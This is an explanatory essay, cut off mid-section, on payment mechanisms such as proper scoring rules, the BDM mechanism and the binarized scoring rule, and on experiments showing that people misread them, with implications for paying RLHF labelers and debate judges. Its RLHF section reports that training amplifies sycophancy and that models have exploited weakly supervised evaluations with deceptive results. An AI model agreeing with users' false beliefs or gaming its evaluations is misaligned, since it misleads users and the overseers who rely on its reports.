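# Incentive schemes that human raters do not understand: what experiments show and what follows for AI feedback and debate judging

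## Truthful mechanisms and what participants believe about them

In economics, a *mechanism* is a rule that turns people's reports into payments or outcomes, such as a sealed-bid auction or a formula that pays forecasters for accuracy. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is, in theory, a participant's best choice. Theorists have designed many such mechanisms, but when experimenters tested some of them, participants often did not report honestly. A likely reason is that they did not understand how their reports affected their pay. This problem now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers pay people for judgments that they use to train and check AI systems.

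### A rater and a formula

Suppose a company shows a rater an AI system's answer to a chemistry question and asks how likely it is that the answer is correct. The rater thinks the probability is 80 percent. An expert will check the answer later, and the company will pay a rater who reported probability q 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the answer is correct and 1 − q² dollars if it is wrong. A report of 0.8 therefore earns 96 cents if the answer is correct and 36 cents if it is wrong.

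Reporting 0.8 maximizes the rater's expected payment only if the rater actually believes 0.8. If p is the rater's belief and q is the report, the expected payment is p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²], which simplifies to 1 − p + 2pq − q². An honest report, with q equal to p, has an expected payment of 1 − p + p². Any other report lowers the expected payment by p² − 2pq + q², or (q − p)², which is positive whenever q differs from p.

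A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that pays people for reporting a probability and gives them the highest expected score for reporting their true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" only if every other report has a lower expected score, which is true of the quadratic formula. Some formulas that seem to reward accuracy are not proper. Suppose the company paid q dollars for a correct answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. A rater who believes an answer has a 0.8 chance of being correct could then expect 68 cents from reporting 0.8 and 80 cents from reporting 1.

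Under the quadratic formula, an honest report has the highest expected payment, but only by a small margin. A rater whose belief is 0.8 has an expected payment of 84 cents for reporting 0.8, 83 cents for 0.7, 80 cents for 0.6 and 75 cents for a noncommittal 0.5. A misreport of ten percentage points costs only 1% of the top payment, because the expected loss is proportional to the square of the error, and the square of 0.1 is 0.01. In the experiments in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), the score was a chance of winning $8, and the same misreport lowered that chance by one percentage point, worth 8 cents on average. Changing the formula would not solve this problem. In the course notes *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), Healy proves that among rules whose payments stay within the same range, none has a stronger incentive at its weakest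 point than the quadratic one. The company can raise the stakes, but a rater who sees little reason to be exact may still misreport by ten percentage points, and the company's data will then be off by that much.

The calculation also assumes that the rater cares only about average earnings. A cautious rater might accept slightly lower average earnings for a steadier payment, and so report a probability closer to 50 percent than they believe. Danz and colleagues paid in chances of winning a fixed prize, which is meant to remove that motive.

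### When the payment depends on other people

Other participants' reports don't affect the rater's payment for the chemistry answer. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy* for the rater, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. Economists call a mechanism with this property *strategy-proof*.

For many judgments, though, no expert will ever settle the matter. If the company asks which of two condolence letters is kinder, it can compare a rater's report only with the reports of other raters. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed over 25 mechanisms for such cases and notes that none of them can make honesty a dominant strategy, since the reward always depends on what others report. The most a designer can offer is a *truthful equilibrium*, in which honesty is each person's best choice provided that the others are honest. A rater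 therefore has to be right about both the formula and the other raters before honesty looks like the best choice. Someone who suspects that the others always choose the longer letter without reading may earn more by doing the same. Many of these mechanisms also have dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as the honest one.

### The rule as the participant sees it

Raters are paid after they report, so a payment formula can affect a report only through what the rater expects it to pay. The *perceived incentive* is the payment rule as the rater believes it to be. A rater who has the same expectations under two different formulas should give the same report under both, while describing a single formula differently may change the report.

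An auction experiment shows how far bidding can depart from the best strategy. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price climbs until one bidder remains. In both, bidders do best by going as high as the item is worth to them and no higher. Kagel and colleagues (1987), as recounted in Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), had people play one format or the other 30 times for a virtual prize whose cash value each bidder knew. The final price matched the theoretical prediction in 76 percent of ascending auctions but in no more than 20 percent of sealed-bid auctions, where prices were still far off after 30 rounds.

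Li explains the difference by what a bidder has to work out. In the sealed format, a bidder who values the prize at $40 can easily see that bidding $50 instead improves the chance of winning. Noticing that all the additional wins come at prices above $40 takes a case-by-case comparison. In the ascending auction, the bidder watches the price pass $40 and can see that winning after that means a loss. The two auctions offer the same incentives in theory, so those incentives cannot explain the difference in bids.

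Lehmann writes, "Perception of incentives affects behavior, not the actual mechanism." On this view, an experimenter who explains a mechanism to participants is testing the explanation. Lehmann suggests checking this directly by writing two equally correct explanations of the same mechanism and seeing whether people behave alike under both. Few experiments come close to this. Most of those in the review avoided explaining the mechanism at all, so they are weak evidence about the mechanism.

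In the same review, Lehmann also makes the stronger claim that if a designer has no way to convey a mechanism to respondents, it "cannot have any effect on their behavior". This follows from the point about perception only if people who do not understand a payment rule have no beliefs about it. But they may still guess at the rule, remember a similar task, or have the organizer's word that honesty pays, and any of these can change what they report.

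Danz and colleagues propose that a mechanism should be *behaviorally incentive compatible*, meaning that its incentives should lead actual people to report honestly and experiments should show that they do. They test whether information about the incentives makes reports more truthful, and whether most people pick the supposedly best payoff when they see only the payoffs. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), the same three economists conclude that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs fall short of this standard.

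### Ignored, misread, trusted, learned or exploited

Participants can stand in at least five relations to a payment rule, and the strong claim fits only one of them comfortably.

They may *ignore* it and report as they would for a flat fee. This is one reading of an experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) that Lehmann discusses. Participants traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn. The asset paid out according to the true share in one group and the market's own closing price in the other. In theory, the second rule gives traders little reason to care about the urn, yet the two markets were equally accurate. But very few participants passed the comprehension check, and Lehmann suspects they may not have understood how the price-based market differed from an ordinary one. People who ignore a rule may still report honestly. According to Lehmann, asking people without any incentive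 mostly works well, and a mechanism is worth having only if it improves on that.

They may *misread* the rule and respond sensibly to a different one. Li warns that a new mechanism can be "deceptively familiar", so that people apply habits that suit an older one. Suppose the rater from the chemistry example mistakes the quadratic formula for the simpler one that pays q or 1 − q. The rater will then claim certainty while believing 0.8. This costs the rater four cents in expectation, which the rater is unlikely to notice, and the company records a confidence of 1 instead of 0.8.

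Participants may take it on trust that honesty is their best strategy. Experimenters often tell respondents that honesty will maximize their pay without explaining how. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method* and finds that it robustly improves accuracy. The payment formula plays no part in this effect, so the experimenter could make the same announcement and pay everyone the same amount. The announcement doesn't have to be true either. Li reports that when Google began to auction advertising space, it wrongly claimed that its format was strategy-proof, apparently by honest mistake. An advertiser who believed the company would have bid truthfully even though truthful bidding was not always best.

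Participants may also learn that honesty pays by watching their scores and adjusting. Lehmann treats this as a second way they can come to perceive it, based on an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) in which respondents saw running scores but got no explanation. But participants don't always learn to be honest. In one of the experiments by Danz and colleagues, false reports became more common as feedback showed participants more of the payoffs.

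Participants may instead understand the rule and exploit it. Gao and colleagues (2014) paid people by comparing their reports with one another's and showed them the possible earnings. According to Lehmann, participants soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid better, and a group on fixed pay was more truthful.

Misreading contradicts the strong claim outright, since the rule changes reports even though nobody understands it, and may make them less truthful. Trust also contradicts the claim if the "scheme" includes what the organizer says about it. A defender could fairly answer that the announcement had the effect and the mechanism had none, but would then be conceding that an unexplained scheme can improve reports. Learning from feedback is a milder counterexample, because participants learn roughly how the rule works without anyone first explaining it. Exploitation is consistent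 with the strong claim, because the participants do understand the rule, but it is evidence against the hope that better explanations would always bring more honesty. All five are compatible with the more modest thesis that a rule affects reports through the incentive participants perceive.

### Where human reports enter AI training

The most common kind of report is a *preference label*, for which a labeler sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many such labels to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts how often labelers prefer one answer to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

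Training can amplify a small bias in the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard idealization, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes toward reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, the model at first agrees with it half the time, and the possible answers differ only in whether they agree. If labelers prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of β. The trained model then agrees 60 percent of the time at β = 1 and 88 percent of the time at β = 5. The effect is weaker if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, since training then has little to amplify.

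Shapira and colleagues consider labelers who like agreement, not labelers who misunderstand their pay. But their algebra does not depend on the motive, so a misunderstood bonus that biased labels in the same direction would have the same result. A developer could not easily tell the two causes apart because, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, a label records which answer won but not why.

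Much of the research on RLHF has ignored labelers' incentives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that earlier work on combining diverse preferences assumed truthful feedback. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), labelers with a stake in the model's behavior have reason to misreport their preferences once they know how developers combine the labels. Standard RLHF in effect applies the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. A voter can therefore help a favorite by ranking its strongest competitor last.

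Developers can also collect probability ratings like the one in the chemistry example, and use them to grade a model's answers or to teach the model how confident to be. Averaging such ratings over many raters tends to cancel out random errors, but not a shared misreading of the payment rule. If a thousand raters each believe 0.8 and report 0.7, their average is 0.7.

In a *debate*, two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for opposite answers before a judge, and the judge's verdict can decide which debater the training rewards. The method is meant for questions the judge could not answer alone, so there may be no better authority to catch a distorted verdict. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* notes that models have already exploited evaluations based on weak supervision, with deceptive results. A judge who hedges because they think the scoring punishes confident verdicts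 under-rewards a debater for a decisive argument.

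## Selling a card worth two dollars: the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak experiments

A distorted report is hard to recognize when only the person making it knows the honest answer. If someone asks $6 for a coffee mug, for example, an experimenter can't tell whether the mug is worth $6 to them or whether they misunderstood how the sale works. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, avoided this problem by having people sell a card that they could otherwise exchange for $2 in cash. The honest price was therefore $2, but most sellers asked for a different amount.

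### How the mechanism works for a seller

The sale followed the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism*, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964. Economists often use it to find out what an item is worth to someone. The seller writes down an asking price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the random price is at least as high as the asking price, the seller sells the item at the random price. Otherwise, the seller keeps the item.

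The asking price therefore decides only whether the seller sells, not how much they receive. If the seller of a $2 card asks $3 instead of $2, the outcome changes only if the random price falls between $2 and $3, and then the seller misses a chance to sell the card for more than it is worth. If they ask $1, the outcome changes only if the random price falls between $1 and $2, and then they sell the card for less than it is worth. Asking $2 avoids both mistakes, whatever price comes up.

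If every price from $0 to $4 is equally likely, a seller who asks b dollars keeps the card with probability b/4 and otherwise sells it for (b + 4)/2 on average. The expected payoff is 2(b/4) + (1 − b/4)(b + 4)/2, which simplifies to 2.5 − (b − 2)²/8. Asking $2 yields $2.50 on average and asking $3 yields $2.375, so a misreport costs the seller little, as it does under the quadratic scoring rule.

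Now suppose the seller wrongly believes that they will receive their own asking price, as in a *first-price auction*, where the winner trades at the price they named. Asking $2 then seems pointless, since the seller would end up with $2 whether or not the card sold. The expected payoff from asking b dollars appears to be 2(b/4) + b(1 − b/4), or 1.5b − b²/4, which is highest when b is 3. The seller therefore asks $3, which would be the best price if their belief were correct, and expects $2.25.

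### What Cason and Plott found

The experiment took place in a classroom, with 245 participants and random prices that ran from $0 up to a limit between $4 and $8. Sellers wrote their asking price on the front of the card, then turned it over and removed a piece of tape to see the random price. Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) report in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* that only 16.7 percent of sellers asked within five cents of $2, the amount printed on the card. On a second attempt, the share rose to 31.1 percent.

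Sellers mostly asked too much, and they asked for more when the random price could go higher. Under the real rule, the highest possible price does not affect the best asking price. But for a seller who expects to receive their own asking price, the best choice is halfway between $2 and the highest possible price, which is $3 when prices stop at $4 and $5 when they stop at $8. When asked what they should receive, some sellers also gave the price they had written down. Cason and Plott concluded that these sellers had mistaken the task for a first-price auction. They call this error a *game-form misconception*, meaning that someone mistakes the rules of one task for those of another. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability of this misreading at about 0.65.

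If that diagnosis is right, the experiment is a real counterexample to Lehmann's strong claim.

### Were the sellers answering a different rule?

People who mistake the BDM task for a first-price auction should do well in a real first-price auction. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) used this idea to test the diagnosis in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. They reproduced the original pattern, with even fewer good answers. Only 7.9 percent of sellers came within five cents of $2 on the first attempt, and 13.5 percent on the second. Participants treated the two tasks as the same even when they saw them side by side with a warning that they were different. This suggests that they confused the two rules, but their prices in the first-price task were not the best ones for that task either. They also did not bid more aggressively when two random prices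 were drawn instead of one, which adds competition. In the working paper that preceded the article, Bull and colleagues conclude that, at a minimum, sellers must have had other misconceptions as well.

Drichoutis and Nayga tried to make the misreading more common. They gave 269 students in Athens a card worth €5, with random prices from €0 to €8. About half sold it under the BDM rule and the rest under a first-price rule. The best asking price was €5 under the BDM rule and €6.50 under the first-price rule. While reading the instructions and choosing a price, each student had to remember either one letter or six. If people switch to a simpler task when their memory is occupied, students remembering six letters under the BDM rule should have shifted their asking prices from €5 toward €6.50.

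At first sight they did. Among students under the BDM rule, the share of prices close to €5 fell from 15 percent with one letter to 5 percent with six, while the share close to €6.50 rose from 2 percent to 11 percent. But prices also became more scattered overall. Drichoutis and Nayga fitted a model in which a number λ measures how strongly people favor better-paying prices. At λ = 0, people choose at random. The estimate was 1.2 for students with one letter. For students with six, it was 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from random choice.

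The model comparison alone is not strong evidence against a misreading. The model in which sellers understood the rule fitted the prices only slightly better than the one in which they mistook it for a first-price auction. When the economists allowed for a mixture of both kinds of seller, the result for the busy students depended on the attitudes to risk they assumed. When they ran the same calculation on Cason and Plott's data, the probability of misreading stayed near 0.65 under every assumption about risk they tried.

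Better evidence comes from a question put to students who thought they had sold the card. After the random price appeared, they wrote down how much they expected to receive. Under the BDM rule, 96 of 113 answers were the random price, which was correct, and only 8 were the student's own asking price. Most of these students knew what they would be paid and still had not asked €5. They may have checked the rule more carefully after seeing the price, but the answers fit Li's point that people can know the rules and still not see which bid is best.

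### The pull of the price range

The effect of the top price has another possible explanation. People answering on a scale often drift toward its middle, and raising the top of the scale raises the middle. For a $2 card and prices up to $8, both explanations predict that sellers will ask too much. Their predictions differ when the card's value is above the middle of the range. A pull toward the middle would then lower the asking price, while sellers who expect to receive their own price would never ask for less than the card is worth.

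Results from such cases conflict. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 participants in Potsdam an object worth either 30 or 60 units, with random prices from 0 to 100. Only 5 percent of those with the 30-unit object and 13 percent of those with the 60-unit object chose a best price. Those with the 60-unit object asked for 73 on average, further from the middle of the scale than the honest answer of 60. Their most common price was 80, which is halfway between 60 and 100 and so almost exactly what the first-price misreading predicts. For the 30-unit object, the misreading predicts about 65, and the most common prices were 50 and 60.

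A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) had 2,575 online participants sell cards worth $1 or $3. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) reports that the average asking price for the $3 card was $2.70 when random prices went up to $4 and $3.16 when they went up to $6. If all sellers expected to receive their own price, the average could not be below $3. Sellers could be drawn toward the middle of the price range, or some could ask $3 while others choose at random, since random choices average to the middle of the range.

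In their first experiment, Horlick and colleagues again found that the average price for a $3 card rose with the top of the range, from about $2.68 to $3.41 and then to $5.45. Their follow-up, planned for February 2026, keeps the range at $0 to $12 and changes the card's value. They predict that sellers will ask too much for a $3 card and too little for a $9 card. The $9 card helps tell the explanations apart because the first-price misreading would instead lead sellers to ask too much for it, $10.50.

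Differences in instructions might explain part of the conflict. Späth's were short and had no examples, whereas Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman gave examples and corrected wrong answers to comprehension questions. Perhaps the examples and corrections removed the first-price misreading but left people unsure what price to ask. The students in Athens are evidence against this explanation, because they also seldom described the misreading, even though they saw no examples of the card sale.

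### When the money makes no difference

Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman also varied the chance that the sales would count for real money. Some participants were certain to be paid according to their choices, others had a 50, 1 or 0.2 percent chance, and a final group knew that all the amounts were hypothetical. The errors were about the same in every group. On average, sellers' prices were off by about half the card's value, and only 15.5 percent of prices were exactly right.

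The hypothetical group read about the same BDM rule as everyone else, so the comparison tests what real payment adds to the description of the rule. Payment had no measurable effect, but the description did, since changing the stated price range moved prices by more than 40 cents. The result is therefore weaker support than it first appears for Lehmann's strong claim that a mechanism people don't grasp cannot affect them.

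A theory of attention offers one reason why money did so little. In *Cognitive costs and misperceived incentives*, Martin and Munoz-Rodriguez (2022) assume that understanding a rule takes effort, and that people make the effort if it seems worthwhile. Their model predicts that making the rule easier to understand will reduce mistakes more reliably than raising the value of understanding it. In their experiments, a treatment that reduced the effort needed improved understanding as much as learning from feedback did.

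Some versions of the task produce far better results. In *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field* (2021), Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues found that 86 percent of participants in rural Uganda bid optimally for a voucher of known value. In a Zurich laboratory, 139 students traded a card worth 8.50 francs by marking whether they would trade at each of 21 listed prices. Seventy percent made the best choice, counting choices within half a franc as correct. With a margin of 50 cents, only 23 percent of Cason and Plott's sellers would pass. Simpler formats don't always help. In *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?*, Brown, Liu and Tsoi compared the BDM mechanism with equivalent but easier procedures, such as a clock with a falling price. According to Drichoutis and colleagues, the mistakes were fairly constant across formats.

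### What a known value can reveal

Cason and Plott were concerned with more than the BDM mechanism. Sellers commonly ask more for an item than buyers offer for it, and many economists take this gap as evidence that people value things more once they own them. Cason and Plott warned that researchers can mistake errors for unusual preferences, because a seller who misreads the rule and asks too much produces the same data.

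The Zurich experiment shows how a card of known value can help separate the two. After trading the card, the students bought or sold a box of chocolates under the same rule. For both items, they also had to enter what they would receive at every price. Among all participants, buyers valued the chocolates at 4.78 francs on average and sellers at 8.62. Among the 81 who had made the best choice for the card and entered every payoff correctly on the first try, the averages were 4.63 and about 7.65. The gap was smaller in this group but still large, so it can occur even when people understand the rule. Careful procedure does not reliably remove the gap either. In *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) report that they failed to replicate the experiment that had traced the gap to participants' misconceptions.

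An item of known value can also show whether flawed reports still rank things correctly. In Späth's experiment, the average price rose from 54 to 73 when the object's value rose from 30 to 60. The order was right, but the difference in price was only 19 units when the difference in value was 30. Späth concludes that the BDM mechanism is suitable for comparing items even when it can't price an individual item accurately. Späth also suggests using items of known value to test participants' understanding in advance, much as companies check annotators with tasks whose answers they already know.

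Misreading, a tendency to choose prices near the middle and random choice can all lead someone to ask $3 for a $2 card. A seller may also ask the right price without understanding the scheme, simply because $2 is the number on the card. In Zurich, 15 of the 98 participants who made the best choice for the card got at least one payoff wrong on the first try, while 29 of the 41 who did not make the best choice got every payoff right.

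The printed value also means that people don't have to decide what the card is worth to them, as they would with an ordinary item. *The Role of Cognitive Costs in Eliciting Valuations* analyzes this problem for someone who understands the BDM mechanism perfectly. How much effort that person should spend on valuing an item depends on which prices are likely, so their stated value can depend on the price range even though they understand the rule. A stated value that changes with the price range is therefore an error for a $2 card but may not be one for a coffee mug.

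## Reporting a known probability under the binarized scoring rule

Suppose an experimenter tells a participant that an urn has an eight-in-ten chance of being red and is otherwise blue. The truthful answer to "How likely is red?" is then 80 percent. In their 2022 experiments, Danz and colleagues asked students questions like this and paid them under the *binarized scoring rule*, which many economists had come to prefer for measuring beliefs. Students who could see what each answer would earn answered wrongly almost twice as often as students who couldn't.

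### How the rule works

The rule turns the quadratic formula from the chemistry example into chances of winning $8. For a reported probability q of red, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) describe how an experimenter can calculate the squared error in the report, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and award the prize if the error is smaller than the number. For a report of 0.8 and a red urn, the squared error is 0.04, so the chance of winning is 96 percent.

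If the urn has an 80 percent chance of being red, the chances of winning are:

| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Since the participant receives either $8 or nothing, they should want the highest overall chance of winning the $8, whatever their attitude to risk. That was the rule's main attraction, and early experiments also found that it produced more accurate reports than the quadratic rule paid in money.

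A report of 0.5 is still tempting because it gives a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn comes up. Unlike the guaranteed 75 cents that the formula would pay in dollars, this leaves a 25 percent chance of winning nothing. An honest report of 0.8 reduces that chance to 16 percent, but to see this the participant has to weight the 96 percent and 36 percent chances of winning by the odds of each color. Someone who just compares the columns sees that moving from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, which looks like a good trade.

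Healy shows that every proper scoring rule has this lopsided trade. For honesty to be the best choice for someone who believes red has probability p, a slightly lower report must raise the payoff for blue p/(1 − p) times as fast as it lowers the payoff for red. This ratio is 4 when p is 0.8 and 99 when p is 0.99. The trade therefore looks better the surer people are of red, if they neglect how unlikely blue is.

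### What students did with the numbers

Danz and colleagues ran the experiment in Pittsburgh, with about 60 students in each condition. In each of ten rounds, students learned the probability that the urn was red (20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent) and reported it. They then saw two balls from the urn and gave a new estimate after each one. The experimenters told everyone that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The conditions differed only in what else students learned about the payment.

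Students with full information saw the chance of winning for each color as they moved a slider to choose their report. Another group had the same information and a calculator that combined the two chances. A third group read a description of how the experimenters would decide who won, but saw no numbers. A fourth group got no details. Students in the feedback condition also began without details, but after each round they learned the chance of winning they had earned.

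The table below shows how often students' first reports in a round differed from the probability they had just read. For the off-center probabilities (20, 30, 70 and 80 percent), the last two columns show how often reports erred toward 50 percent or toward the nearer end of the scale. The few remaining errors were on the wrong side of 50 percent.

| Condition | All false reports | At 50% | Off-center | Off-center, toward 50% | Off-center, toward nearer end |
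|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

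Only 15 percent of students with full information reported the known probability correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent of those with no details. Few of the errors came from accidentally misplacing the slider. The average false report under full information was off by 17 percentage points, and students still got 40.6 percent of the off-center probabilities wrong when reports within five points were counted as correct.

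These students also showed *center bias*, meaning that they reported probabilities closer to 50 percent than the ones they had been given. Within the full-information group, errors toward the center outnumbered errors toward the nearer end of the scale, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison between groups gives much clearer evidence, since students who saw the numbers erred toward the center almost five times as often as students with no details.

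The same thing happened when students had to work out the answer. After seeing a ball, students with full information answered exactly 50 percent in 11.6 percent of the cases where the correct answer was well away from both 50 percent and certainty, compared with 2.9 percent for students with no details.

A mathematically inclined student could work out the entire rule from the description without numbers. Students read that they would win if the urn was red and their report was above the smaller of two random numbers, or if the urn was blue and their report was below the larger. For a report of q, the chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. Yet students who read this description made far fewer false reports than students who saw the resulting chances on the screen. This comparison of two correct explanations comes close to the test that Lehmann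 proposed.

### Learning the wrong lesson from feedback

In the feedback condition, the rate of false reports started at the level of the no-details group and reached that of the full-information group within four rounds. Danz and colleagues attribute the increase to center bias that grows as students learn the incentives. Their figures only partly support this, because errors toward the center rose by less than 6 percentage points between the first two rounds and the last two, while errors toward the nearer end of the scale rose by 12.

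The form of the feedback may explain why. Students saw only the chance of winning they had earned for the color that came up. When the chance of red was 80 percent, a student who reported 0.8 would usually see a 96 percent chance of winning and could reasonably think that 0.9 would have been better. The full-information screen showed the chances for both colors, which made the appeal of balancing them more obvious. With 60 students and only two rounds at each end, the figures are too rough to settle this. But if the explanation is right, different ways of revealing the same rule can push reports in opposite directions.

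### Choosing among the payoffs directly

Danz and colleagues' second test of behavioral incentive compatibility looks only at choices among the payoffs. In this test, 162 participants chose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue ticket, with the chances of winning that the binarized rule assigns to one possible report. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20 percent in one decision and 30 percent in the other. Nobody asked them to report a belief, so they had no reason to worry about lying or about what the question meant.

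When the probability was 20 percent, 50.6 percent of participants chose a pair closer to the center than the best one and 19.8 percent chose a more extreme pair, so fewer than a third chose the best pair. When it was 30 percent, 38.3 percent chose a pair closer to the center and 18.5 percent chose one closer to the nearer extreme. The binarized rule fails this test too, although these participants, unlike those in the reporting experiments, had not been told that an accurate report was best.

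Neither test compares the rule with no payment at all. Every group in the reporting experiments faced the same incentives, including the students who knew nothing about them. The experiments show that displaying the numbers made reporting worse, but not whether the students would have reported as well for a flat fee.

### How the display changed a conclusion about gender

Economists usually draw conclusions from reported beliefs that they can't check, rather than from reports of a known probability. To see whether center bias could change such a conclusion, Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund, which had found that men enter competitions more often than women, partly because men are more confident.

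In the new version, students in California added two-digit numbers and chose whether to earn a fixed amount for each correct answer or compete in a group of four in which only the winner was paid. They also reported how likely they were to have ranked first, second, third and fourth. All of them faced the binarized rule, but only half saw its numerical incentives.

Among students who did not see the numbers, men put their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who did, the gap was 4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the numbers, women were 26 points less likely than men to enter the tournament, and accounting for confidence reduced the difference to 15 points. With the numbers, the difference was 36 points before accounting for confidence and 38 points after. A researcher with data only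 from students who saw the numbers would conclude that confidence explained none of the gender gap in tournament entry.

Center bias should have this effect. If a fraction α of people report the same central value whatever they believe, the measured difference between two groups shrinks to 1 − α times the true one. In data for a reward model, the same shrinkage would understate how much better a good answer is than a bad one. The gender result is less certain than the urn results. The groups had only 74 and 68 students, and the two estimates of the confidence gap have standard errors of 5 and 6 points, so a difference of 11 points between them could be due to chance.

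### Misunderstanding or hedging?

Danz and colleagues estimate how much each cause contributed to false reports of off-center probabilities by comparing error rates across conditions. Students told no details of the incentives made errors 20.3 percent of the time, which is 38 percent of the full-information rate of 52.8 percent. The economists attribute this share to the task itself, since these students could not have been reacting to numbers they had not seen. The calculator lowered the error rate from 52.8 to 39.8 percent, so they attribute another 25 percent of the errors to students' failure to combine the two chances. The remaining 37 percent come from responses to other features of the incentives, which might include deliberate hedging.

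The 25 percent probably understates the role of failures to combine the chances, because a calculator helps only those who use it and follow the result. In the calculator group, students who did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers made fewer false reports, while in the other two groups test scores made no difference. But the calculator also asked students to enter their true belief, which may have reminded some of them to report it.

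The calculator had a larger effect on errors toward the center. These errors rose from 5.8 to 28.3 percent of off-center reports when participants saw the numbers, and the calculator reduced them to 16.9 percent, removing about half of the increase. People who fully understood the rule and still preferred equal chances would have had little reason to change their answers after using the calculator, so much of the center bias looks like a mistake about the overall chance of winning.

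The students' explanations suggest that hedging and misunderstanding often went together. One student, who was "pretty risk adverse", mostly stayed near 50 percent because that gave a 75 percent chance of $8 regardless of the urn. The choice was clearly deliberate, but the reasoning would make sense only if the rule paid in money, because when the prize is $8 or nothing, a 75 percent chance is no safer than an 84 percent chance. Another student believed that keeping both chances at 75 percent was the best way to make money, which is wrong when the known probability is 80 percent.

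Some people may prefer an equal chance of winning whichever urn comes up, even if their overall chance is lower. Economists have theories of such preferences, and Danz and colleagues do not rule them out. Ordinary risk aversion is a poor explanation for the false reports, because students' choices in separate gambles did not predict them. *Belief Elicitation*, the 2020 working-paper version, attributed the false reports to a "biased perception" of the incentives.

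Students in the full-information group were more likely to say they understood the scheme than students given no details, yet they reported less truthfully. In the full-information group, 80 percent agreed that they understood how the experimenters would calculate their pay, and 83 percent that they understood how their reports affected it. In the group with no details, the figures were 72 and 70 percent. Seeing the numbers may have helped students understand the separate payoffs without showing them which report was best. At least some students knew that they were misreporting, since only 70 percent of the full-information group said they had always given their most accurate guess, compared with 85 percent of the group with no details.

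Tests of people's understanding give different results from their own ratings of it. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) paid 99 online participants for reporting known probabilities under a version of the BDM mechanism, the method from the card sale. The participant reports a probability, and the experimenter draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is no higher than the report, the participant wins a prize if the event happens. If it is higher, the participant wins the prize with a percentage chance equal to the number. Someone who believes the event has an 80 percent chance should therefore report 80, because that report always gives them the option they think is more likely to win.

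About half of Sun's participants learned these details, and the others heard only that honesty was in their interest. Compared with the uninformed group, false reports were only 1 percentage point more common among informed participants who then answered all four questions about the details correctly, but 23 points more common among those who missed at least one. The errors of those who missed a question moved toward the center. This suggests that a full explanation increases false reports mainly when people don't understand it. But people who miss such questions may also be less attentive in general and may have made more errors even without the explanation. The uninformed group took no test, so Sun could not identify similar people in that group for comparison.

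### Listening to pairs of participants

In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel observed reasoning more directly by having pairs of Ohio State students agree on each answer over chat. They then searched the conversations for signs that a pair was trying to profit from a report it did not believe. Some pairs faced the binarized rule. Others used a price list, a form of the BDM mechanism with 100 rows, each offering a choice between winning if the event happens and winning with a stated chance. A third group learned no details of the payment.

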